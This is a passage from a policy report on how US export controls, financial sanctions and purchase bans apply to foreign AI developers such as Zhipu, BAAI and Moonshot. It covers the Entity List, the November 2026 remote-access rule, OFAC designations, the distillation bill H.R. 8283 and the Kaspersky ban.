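The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury joins them where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department can propose a listing by sending it to the chair, who comes from Commerce. The committee then has 30 days to vote, unless all the members agree to wait. A simple majority is enough to add a company. A department that disagrees with the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The same rules were in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

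After the committee decides, BIS drafts and publishes a final rule. Federal agencies normally have to propose a rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these steps. The committee's decision also counts as every member department's clearance to publish. In practice, the White House can still hold back a listing, as it did with DeepSeek.

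The rule that listed Zhipu appeared in the Federal Register on 16 January 2025 and took effect the same day. It names ten companies in the group, including subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, because a listing does not automatically cover a company's affiliates. BIS justified the listing in one sentence, accusing the companies of advancing China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". Goods already on their way to a port could still leave without a new licence until mid-February.

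BIS can also act less publicly by telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence to supply a named customer, usually in an "is informed" letter. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets officials give this notice orally, provided that a written version follows within two working days. This is much faster than a committee vote, but the notice binds only the exporter that receives it. Other suppliers can keep supplying the customer until BIS contacts them or the committee puts the customer on the public list.

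### What suppliers need a licence for

Zhipu's suppliers need a licence for "all items subject to the EAR". The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of goods that have civilian as well as military uses. They cover:

- goods, software and technology located in the United States;
- American products anywhere in the world;
- foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software;
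- some foreign products made with American technology or equipment.

They generally do not cover information and software that someone has published for anyone to obtain.

The requirement therefore extends well beyond chips. Most Chinese companies can buy an American office printer without a licence, but Zhipu cannot. A licence is needed whether the listed company is the purchaser, the final user or an intermediary. Exporters also cannot use the standard exemptions, known as licence exceptions, unless the company's entry on the list allows them.

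An exporter can still apply for a licence, and each entry states how BIS will review the application. Zhipu's entries carry a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS will refuse unless the exporter persuades it otherwise. Some entries carry a stricter "policy of denial", and others allow case-by-case review, with no starting assumption. Malay Mail (2025), reporting on Zhipu, said that licences to supply listed companies are "generally denied".

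Some entries also have a "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to more products made outside the United States with American technology. BIS gave this footnote to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, in March 2025, but had not given it to Zhipu two months earlier. The footnote probably makes little difference for the most advanced AI chips, since a separate rule already covers those made abroad with American technology, but it matters more for ordinary chips and components.

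### How a company gets off

A listed company can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal, a right that BIS (2008) added to the regulations. The committee votes on the request under the same 30-day rule, but removal requires a unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a company on the list, unless another department takes the dispute to a higher body. The company cannot appeal the decision within the agency.

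The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS. The review can leave a listed company worse off, because the members also consider whether to add its affiliates.

BIS may remove a company from the list if it has stopped the conduct it was listed for and is unlikely to resume it, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. This test suits a distributor that once sent goods to a forbidden buyer and has since improved its checks. It is harder to apply to Zhipu because the listing rule does not identify the research or the military projects that BIS objected to. The company would have to guess what to stop and then convince every department on the committee that it had stopped.

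A company can also leave the list for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The rule that added Zhipu also removed three Indian bodies, two of them nuclear research centres. BIS said removing them would help the United States and India cooperate on energy and critical minerals, and did not mention any change in their conduct. If removal from a safety list also depended on diplomacy, developers would have less reason to fix their models.

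### From surveillance to AI research

A 2008 change to the grounds for listing made the Entity List usable against AI developers. Since then, the conduct that leads to a listing "need not involve items or activities" that US export rules cover (BIS 2008), so BIS can list a developer without showing that it misused American chips.

In October 2019, BIS listed eight Chinese technology companies and 20 public security bodies in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uighurs and other Muslims. The companies included the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) accused them of enabling repression, arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance". In *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights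 Violations*, the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that this was probably the first time BIS had used the list over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve US-controlled goods.

The 2019 listings are the closest precedent for a safety listing, because BIS acted when AI products were helping to harm people. BIS also tailored the restrictions, with a presumption of denial for most goods but case-by-case review for some, including certain medical products and consumer goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. Still, BIS objected to how the police used the technology, not to a fault in it, since a face recognition system that made no mistakes would have been just as useful for tracking Uighurs.

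Zhipu was listed on broader grounds. BIS accused the company of doing research that advanced military modernisation, but not of selling a particular product to the army or diverting American goods. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). The same grounds could cover almost any leading Chinese developer, since a capable general-purpose model has military uses whether or not its developer intends them.

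In March 2025 BIS listed BAAI and another Beijing company. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused them of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes", and of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support military modernisation. The same rule added six subsidiaries of the cloud and server company Inspur and four companies involved in building supercomputers.

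Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI called its listing unjustified, saying that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither point answers the accusation, because an army can read published research too. But the listing criteria don't require the committee to consider a developer's safety work, so it could cut off a careful developer as readily as a reckless one.

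BIS did not base any of these listings on how people could misuse a model, for example to write cyberattacks. The November 2026 listings of Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary concerned chip diversion. The regulation's examples of conduct that can justify a listing include supporting terrorists, supplying conventional weapons and obstructing official checks on how a buyer uses American goods. Releasing a dangerous AI model is not among the examples, but they are not exhaustive, so the committee could decide that such a release was contrary to national security.

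### What a listing leaves untouched

A listed developer can still read American papers. It can also download an American open-weight model and build on it, because the export rules generally exclude published software. It can publish its own work too, and American researchers are free to read it.

The list also has no effect on models that people have already downloaded. Replacing products built on such a model can take months of work, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and the list does not require anyone to replace them.

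A listing also does not stop the developer from selling abroad. An American company may pay to run a listed developer's model, and needs an export licence only if it sends the developer something the rules cover, such as its own unpublished software for the developer to adapt. These sales may become more important. The committee found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so developers can earn money from models whose files are free to download.

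The most serious gap in the controls was that a developer short of chips could rent computing power instead. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The guidance was less clear about a Malaysian company that bought the chips itself and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet.

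### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS addressed rented computing in an interim final rule, which it released on 15 November 2026 and which took effect four days later. An interim final rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement from the agency that issues export controls.

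The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres rather than declaring cloud computing an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

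Computing is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer, faster chips. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips below the threshold to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but developers usually train their largest models on thousands of chips.

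Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share resources and work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot split a large cluster into small sites on paper.
- An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold.
- Chips built into a foreign-made server still count.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster.

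The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, though qualifying American companies are exempt. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Data centres and chip exporters have to check who owns or controls their customers.

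In the same document, BIS formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced. It also cancelled the rule's export classification for model weights, which had covered the most powerful closed models but not open-weight ones. BIS has tightened its control over the computing that developers use to train models while dropping a specific control on the models themselves.

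The remote-access rule depends on where a company is headquartered and how much computing it uses, so BIS does not have to prove anything about the company's conduct. A company cannot avoid the rule by changing its name or setting up a new subsidiary if its ultimate parent is still in China. But a Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly and withholds the dangerous ones loses the same access as one that does neither.

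### Has listing slowed developers down?

Zhipu and its Chinese rival Moonshot face overlapping American controls, which the table compares. None of the listing rules described above names Moonshot.

| | General chip controls | Entity List | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | All companies with headquarters in China | Named companies | All companies with headquarters in China |
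| What needs a licence | Advanced chips and servers | Anything subject to US export rules | Advanced chips for data centres that rent them significant computing |
| Finding about the company's conduct | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yes | Not in the rules above | Yes |

When BIS listed Zhipu, the company said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business, though it had reason to reassure investors and customers. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and to Zhipu's work with foreign partners.

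Zhipu's later models support its own forecast more than the case for the listing. Twenty months after the listing, its open-weight model was ahead of those from unlisted Chinese rivals in cyber skill. This is a weak test, since the companies differ in money and talent, and nobody knows what Zhipu would have built with free access to American supplies. But if the listing had seriously handicapped Zhipu, one would expect its model to have trailed those of its unlisted rivals.

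One likely explanation is that the listing took away little that Zhipu could otherwise have had. Like every Chinese developer, it already needed a licence for the most advanced chips. Zhipu's disadvantage against its Chinese rivals may have grown in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, including chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Zhipu's Entity List entries still carry the presumption of denial. The listing could therefore keep Zhipu from buying chips that its rivals can buy, if BIS grants the rivals' licences and China lets the chips in.

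By late November 2026, Zhipu was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation that American developers had built into their services. The new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. The story does not attribute any of the delay to the Entity List, and the safeguards were already delaying the model before the remote-access rule could have had much effect.

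In the worst case, where it loses all its overseas computing, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. The rule still allows rentals below the threshold, and BIS may grant licences above it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the industry's troubles to both the compute rule and the distillation crackdown.

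The rule may already be affecting the rental market. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Rental prices also fall for other reasons, such as new supply, so a 7 per cent drop within a month is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

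Developers may also find ways to manage with less computing power. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, about the size it had planned for the delayed GLM-5.5.

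## Freezing assets and barring payments: financial sanctions

The Entity List restricts what a developer can buy, but Americans may still be its customers. An OFAC designation, which puts the developer on the SDN List, freezes its US assets and bars US persons (Americans anywhere, US companies and anyone on US soil) from paying it, supplying it or using its services without a licence. Bessent's threat in July 2026 pointed to measures of this kind, and in October the government froze the US assets of a small Chinese AI start-up and its backers.

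### How OFAC lists a target

Most designations rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under it, the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and issues an executive order describing the conduct for which OFAC may list people. Congress can also create grounds for listing by statute, as it did for the theft of trade secrets.

OFAC's staff then compile a file of evidence, which can include classified intelligence, company records and press reports, and consult the State and Justice Departments. They don't warn the target, because it could use the time to move its money. The freeze takes effect immediately, and OFAC posts the name on its website and then publishes a notice in the Federal Register. OFAC explains little in these notices. In one from May 2026, it named people and ships and justified listing them by saying it had determined that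 they met the legal criteria (OFAC, 2026). The press release usually describes the conduct in more detail.

A US bank that holds a listed company's money must freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The company still owns the money but cannot use it. OFAC can fine a business that breaks the rules by mistake, so banks and large companies routinely screen their customers and suppliers against the list. To limit the damage to others, OFAC can issue general licences, which allow anyone to make a certain type of transaction, such as winding down a contract by a set date.

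### Subsidiaries and foreign banks

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a freeze also covers any company in which listed parties directly or indirectly own a stake of half or more, even if OFAC has never named it. OFAC adds their stakes together, so a start-up is covered if one listed investor holds 30 per cent and another holds 20. Listing a Chinese developer would therefore also freeze the wholly owned Singapore subsidiary through which it sells abroad, whereas BIS would have to list that subsidiary separately. The rule does not cover a listed company's owners, so the developer's own shareholders would be unaffected.

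OFAC often names subsidiaries that its 50 percent rule already covers, which saves banks from having to work out who owns them. It listed Shanghai Heiying, a Chinese cybersecurity company, because Zhou Shuai, a listed individual, owned or controlled it. Zhou was the majority owner, so the rule would have covered the company even if OFAC had not named it.

Foreign banks are not US persons, but most dollar payments pass through a bank in the United States. A foreign bank that sends a listed company's payment this way causes the American bank to break the law, and US authorities can punish the foreign bank for it. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. OFAC can also list a foreign bank that gives material support to a sanctions target. Many banks therefore refuse a listed company's business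 in any currency.

### What a listed AI developer would lose

The table shows the likely effects of a full designation on the businesses around a developer, assuming that OFAC issues no licence.

| | US persons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| API customers (businesses that connect their software to the developer's hosted model) | Must stop using and paying for the service | May continue if no US person or US bank is involved |
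| Investors | Cannot buy or sell shares or receive dividends | May continue, but risk being listed for supporting the developer |
| Cloud suppliers | Must close the developer's accounts | May continue, with the same risk |
| Banks | Must freeze and report its money | Risk penalties for dollar payments |
| Users of its downloaded open-weight models | Can probably continue if they do not pay or serve the developer | May continue |

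An American business that had built a product on the developer's API would have to switch to another model the same day and could not collect a refund for unused credit. Investors could not sell their shares, though OFAC often allows a period for selling them to non-Americans.

Financial sanctions would restrict rented computing more simply than BIS's remote-access rule, which allows rentals below a threshold. An American cloud company could not rent a listed developer even one chip. A Malaysian data centre could legally keep the developer as a customer, but it might depend on American suppliers, lenders or other customers who would object.

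The effect of these sanctions depends on how much business the developer does abroad. A developer that sells to Chinese customers, is paid in yuan and runs its models in Chinese data centres would lose little at first. One trying to win foreign customers would lose much more, because its American customers would have to leave and many others would find it hard to pay.

### Getting off the list

A listed company can ask OFAC in writing to reconsider, arguing that the evidence is wrong or that circumstances have changed. It can offer remedies, such as replacing its directors or selling a stake. OFAC has no deadline for deciding, and a company that is refused can sue.

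Such remedies sometimes lead to removal from the list. OFAC listed the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018 because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska. It delisted Rusal in January 2019, after Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70 per cent to below 45 per cent. Delisting can also be a diplomatic concession. In October 2026 the United States delisted the Venezuelan politician Jorge Rodríguez during negotiations, according to Legal 500's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

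An AI developer could find it harder to offer a remedy. If OFAC had listed it for training a model on stolen material, it could replace its managers and delete its own copy of the model, but if it had already released the weights openly, it could not recall the copies others had downloaded.

### Cyberattacks and election interference

The main cyber sanctions order, Executive Order 13694 of 2015, covers people responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad and those who give them material or technological support. In January 2025, OFAC used it to list Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker involved in a breach of the Treasury's own network, and a cybersecurity company in Sichuan, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025). The company was linked to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American phone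 companies. OFAC has also used the order against spyware makers.

OFAC could list an AI developer for supporting hackers if the developer knowingly let them use its hosted model, especially if it ignored warnings about particular accounts. The case would be much weaker if a criminal used an open-weight model the developer had published, because the developer might never have heard of the criminal. Treating publication as support would also expose the developers of many ordinary security tools to sanctions.

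Executive Order 13848, issued in 2018, authorises sanctions for foreign interference in American elections. On 31 December 2024 OFAC used it against the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that the Treasury accused of working for Russian military intelligence. According to the Treasury, the centre used generative AI to produce false stories quickly and spread them through at least 100 websites posing as news outlets. The Treasury said it had also built its own server to run the AI tools, so that foreign hosting companies could not block it. The same day, OFAC listed an Iranian organisation over election interference.

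OFAC did not list the makers of the AI tools. That was reasonable, since the centre chose which lies to spread and whom to target. But an operator that runs an AI model on its own server no longer needs the developer, and can keep using the model after its assets are frozen.

### Trade-secret theft

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which took effect in January 2023, targets foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from "significant" theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also threaten US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The law also covers those who give the thieves significant support. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that such sanctions are appealing because lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thief, or whoever profits from the theft, is abroad.

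The government first used the law on 24 February 2026, when it sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* describes the coordination between the Justice, Treasury and State Departments as a sign of broader enforcement.

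The second case concerned AI. According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of company material about its AI chips and computing systems. He had founded a start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and said it could replicate Google's computing infrastructure. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to the incubator.

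MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), the State Department treated that investment as significant support connected to the theft, but did not establish that MiraclePlus had taken anything from Google. The case is a warning to anyone who funds AI start-ups, because an incubator makes many small investments and may know little about where a founder's technology came from.

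The sanctions also show that a listing requires different proof from a conviction. A jury had convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but in August a judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. The Justice Department is appealing. The sanctions law does not require such intent, so the ruling did not prevent the sanctions. China's commerce ministry called them "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

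The five entities are not on the SDN List. For each of the three linked to MiraclePlus, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out five restrictions under a separate "menu-based" list:

- a freeze on property and a ban on transactions, except imports of goods;
- a ban on loans above $10 million in any 12 months from US financial institutions;
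- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on US persons buying significant amounts of the entity's shares or debt.

The freeze makes most of the other four measures redundant, but they are included because the law requires at least five from its menu. OFAC gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, but allowed no such period for Zhisuan.

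Distillation fits this law less well. A developer that distils a rival's model collects answers the rival sends to its customers, and never obtains the secret weights. The government could argue that using thousands of fake accounts to extract a model's abilities is theft by deception, but it would have to show that what the developer extracted was still secret. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that even the White House considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against large-scale distillation.

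### H.R. 8283, the House bill on distillation

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, would make distillation itself a ground for sanctions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. On 5 August two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill on the same subject, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, which went to the Banking Committee.

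As introduced, the House bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have got around access controls, used fraudulent credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the intent to build or improve another model from the volume and timing of the queries, the use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

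The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish their names in a watchlist, the "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The End-User Review Committee would have to vote on adding the attackers, and any affiliates they own at least half of, to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the attackers' assets under IEEPA. The bill also covers foreign businesses that sell access to American models through accounts designed to evade location limits, but exempts services that merely help people reach the open internet.

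The bill as introduced would require an Entity List vote only for attacks that occur after the State Department finishes its first assessment. In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Under the bill, that accusation could lead only to an asset freeze, not to a required vote.

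Critics raise two main objections. First, terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so they make a poor basis for federal sanctions. Critics would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Second, the public list could rest on AI companies' disclosures rather than on independently checked evidence, so critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

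The objection to terms of service is persuasive. The bill as introduced applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they are based, so a London researcher who trained a small model on an American chatbot's answers could be covered just for breaking the chatbot's terms. The government would probably ignore such a case, but the text does not require it to. The bill also worsens the evidence problem by barring the State Department from publishing developers' confidential information without their permission.

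In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's penalties to affect "very few additional people and entities" and administration to cost $35 million by 2031. The president can already restrict foreign companies by other routes, so the bill would mainly add a clear legal ground and a timetable. It would not require a finding that the resulting model was dangerous.

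### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers materials in any format, whether or not anyone pays for them, and the statute's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of ideas.

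The exemption helped defeat President Trump's attempt to shut down TikTok in 2020. The Commerce Department had used IEEPA to bar app stores from offering the Chinese-owned video app and American companies from hosting its traffic. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania temporarily blocked the restrictions, finding that TikTok users were exchanging informational materials and that cutting off the app's services would at least indirectly stop that exchange. President Biden withdrew Trump's order in 2021, before any appeals court had settled the question.

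There is a good argument that the same protection covers a published open-weight model, which is a finished file that people exchange across borders, much like a CD-ROM. The exemption excludes some material under export controls, but those controls generally don't cover published software. The best counterargument is that model weights perform tasks rather than convey ideas, so a court might treat them as a machine. But much of what CD-ROMs hold is also software, and the law makes no exception for information that a computer uses. A ban on downloading a free model would probably fail under IEEPA, although no court has decided the question.

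A hosted model has a weaker claim. OFAC's regulations generally exclude material that did not exist when the parties made their deal, and a chatbot writes its answers after the customer has paid. Unlike TikTok, a chatbot also does not mainly carry messages between people.

The exemption for informational materials limits which transactions the government can ban, but not whom it can list. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the department sanctioned four entities in May 2026, partly for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces. The law gives photographs as an example of informational materials, but the suppliers were still sanctioned. OFAC could likewise freeze a developer's money while Americans kept downloading its model.

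### Van Loon and software that nobody controls

The other limit comes from a cryptocurrency case. Tornado Cash mixes many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who sent money to whom. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared public database. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or stop the main contracts. OFAC listed Tornado Cash in 2022, including the addresses of those contracts, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

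Six Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its authority. IEEPA allows the government to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them, and that closing such gaps was up to Congress. OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

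Developers of open-weight models, like those of Tornado Cash, cannot recall what they have released. But each copy of a model sits on a computer whose owner can delete it, whereas nobody could remove the Tornado Cash programs. The developer also usually holds the copyright and may attach conditions to the licence. Where large commercial users need a separate agreement, as under some recent Chinese licences, the developer has a financial interest that OFAC could block. A model released for any use, with no payment owed, is closer to Tornado Cash but still not identical. *Van Loon* also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

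Neither limit protects the developer as a company, because OFAC can reach its bank accounts, staff and contracts. The informational-materials exemption protects people who only copy or run the model better than *Van Loon* does.

American sites that host AI model files might respond to sanctions by taking down far more than the law requires until OFAC tells them what is allowed, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's source code. GitHub, an American website where programmers share software, removed the code and suspended its developers' accounts after OFAC listed Tornado Cash in 2022. It restored the code after OFAC explained that Americans could still copy it, put it online and teach with it.

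### Sanctions by the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK can also freeze a listed party's assets and forbid their own citizens and companies to make money available to it. In 2023 the EU listed two Russian facial recognition companies, NtechLab and Tevian, after the Moscow authorities used their technology to detain protesters. This is closer to a safety listing than OFAC's 2024 action, because the EU listed the companies that made the AI. In December 2025 the UK listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Russian organisation that OFAC had listed a year earlier.

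The EU and the UK both look at control as well as ownership, so a freeze can extend to a company that a listed party runs with a minority stake. To impose sanctions, the EU needs all its member states to agree, while a UK minister can decide alone. The euro and the pound give the EU and the UK less power over foreign banks than the dollar gives the US, so their sanctions would hurt a Chinese developer mainly by cutting it off from European and British customers.

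## Keeping a developer out of the home market

Financial sanctions freeze a developer's money and, as a side effect, cut it off from its American customers. A government that mainly wants to keep a product out of its own market can restrict the buyers and sellers directly. The United States has three instruments for this, and each applies to a different group.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What it forbids | Example |
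|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Section 1260H) | The Pentagon and, increasingly, its contractors | Contracts with listed companies | Alibaba and Baidu |
| Commerce's technology-supply power | The foreign supplier and anyone who sells its product in the United States | Selling, updating or reselling a banned product | Kaspersky antivirus software |
| Purchase and use bans | Public bodies, their staff and sometimes contractors | Buying a product or using it on official devices | DeepSeek |

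### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies every year until the end of 2030. The list covers companies with ties to the Chinese army and those that contribute to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces. To be listed, a company must also operate directly or indirectly in the United States, according to the notice the Department of Defense (2026) published in June.

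That last condition gives companies an unusual way off the list. When the Pentagon added 65 companies in June 2026, it removed ten others because they did not operate in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A Chinese developer could in principle get off the list by giving up its American business, even if it kept its military ties. It is unclear whether a developer operates "indirectly" in the United States just because Americans download its model.

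The Pentagon's Section 1260H list now has 188 companies, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Alibaba and Baidu both develop large AI models, as does Tencent, which the Pentagon added in January 2025. Section 1260H sets no immediate penalty, but later laws have added some (Holland & Knight, 2026). Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later. The Pentagon also may not hire a company whose lobbyists work for a listed one, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

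Congress has also used the list in laws that affect other agencies. New biotechnology rules would bar federal agencies from buying from listed biotechnology companies or contracting with businesses that use those companies' equipment (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026). A similar rule for AI would affect far more businesses than the Pentagon's own ban. The president must also report every two years on whether any company on the list qualifies for a separate Treasury list that restricts American investment.

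A listing can hurt a company before any of these rules apply. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon published a version of the list that named Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. The news still moved the companies' share prices, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). Some companies on the list have challenged the Pentagon in court.

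### Commerce's power and the Kaspersky ban

The Commerce Department can ban a foreign technology for private buyers as well. Under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in May 2019, it may prohibit transactions in information technology from companies that a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Commerce must first find that the product poses an undue risk of sabotage, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans. Because the order covers safety, it suits dangerous AI better than most trade lists do, but only if the AI comes from a foreign adversary.

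The Commerce Department can act against one company or write a rule for a whole class of products. In January 2025 it issued a rule for cars that bars certain Chinese and Russian software for connectivity or automated driving, starting with the 2027 model year. In October 2026 Zhou reported that the US government was still not banning Chinese open-weight models.

The Commerce Department first used the power to ban a single company's products in 2024, against Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives frequent updates from its maker. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could order Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, plant malicious code or withhold updates. It did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of this. Commerce gave Kaspersky its preliminary findings in October 2023 and later rejected the company's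 proposals for reducing the risk.

Commerce announced the ban on 20 June 2024 and introduced it in two stages:

- From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers.
- From 29 September, it could not send updates to existing customers or run its cloud-based threat-detection network on their computers. Other companies also had to stop reselling its software or building it into their own products.

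People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty. But antivirus software without updates soon misses new threats, so customers had about three months to find a replacement. Kaspersky began closing its American business in July and moved its customers to another product, UltraAV. Some customers were surprised when UltraAV installed automatically.

Alongside Commerce's ban, BIS put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, and OFAC put 12 executives, but not the company itself, on the SDN List. The government had already judged the software too risky for its own computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove it in September 2017, and Congress passed a wider government ban that December, but private customers could still buy it for almost seven years after the Homeland Security order.

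### Bans on government purchase and use

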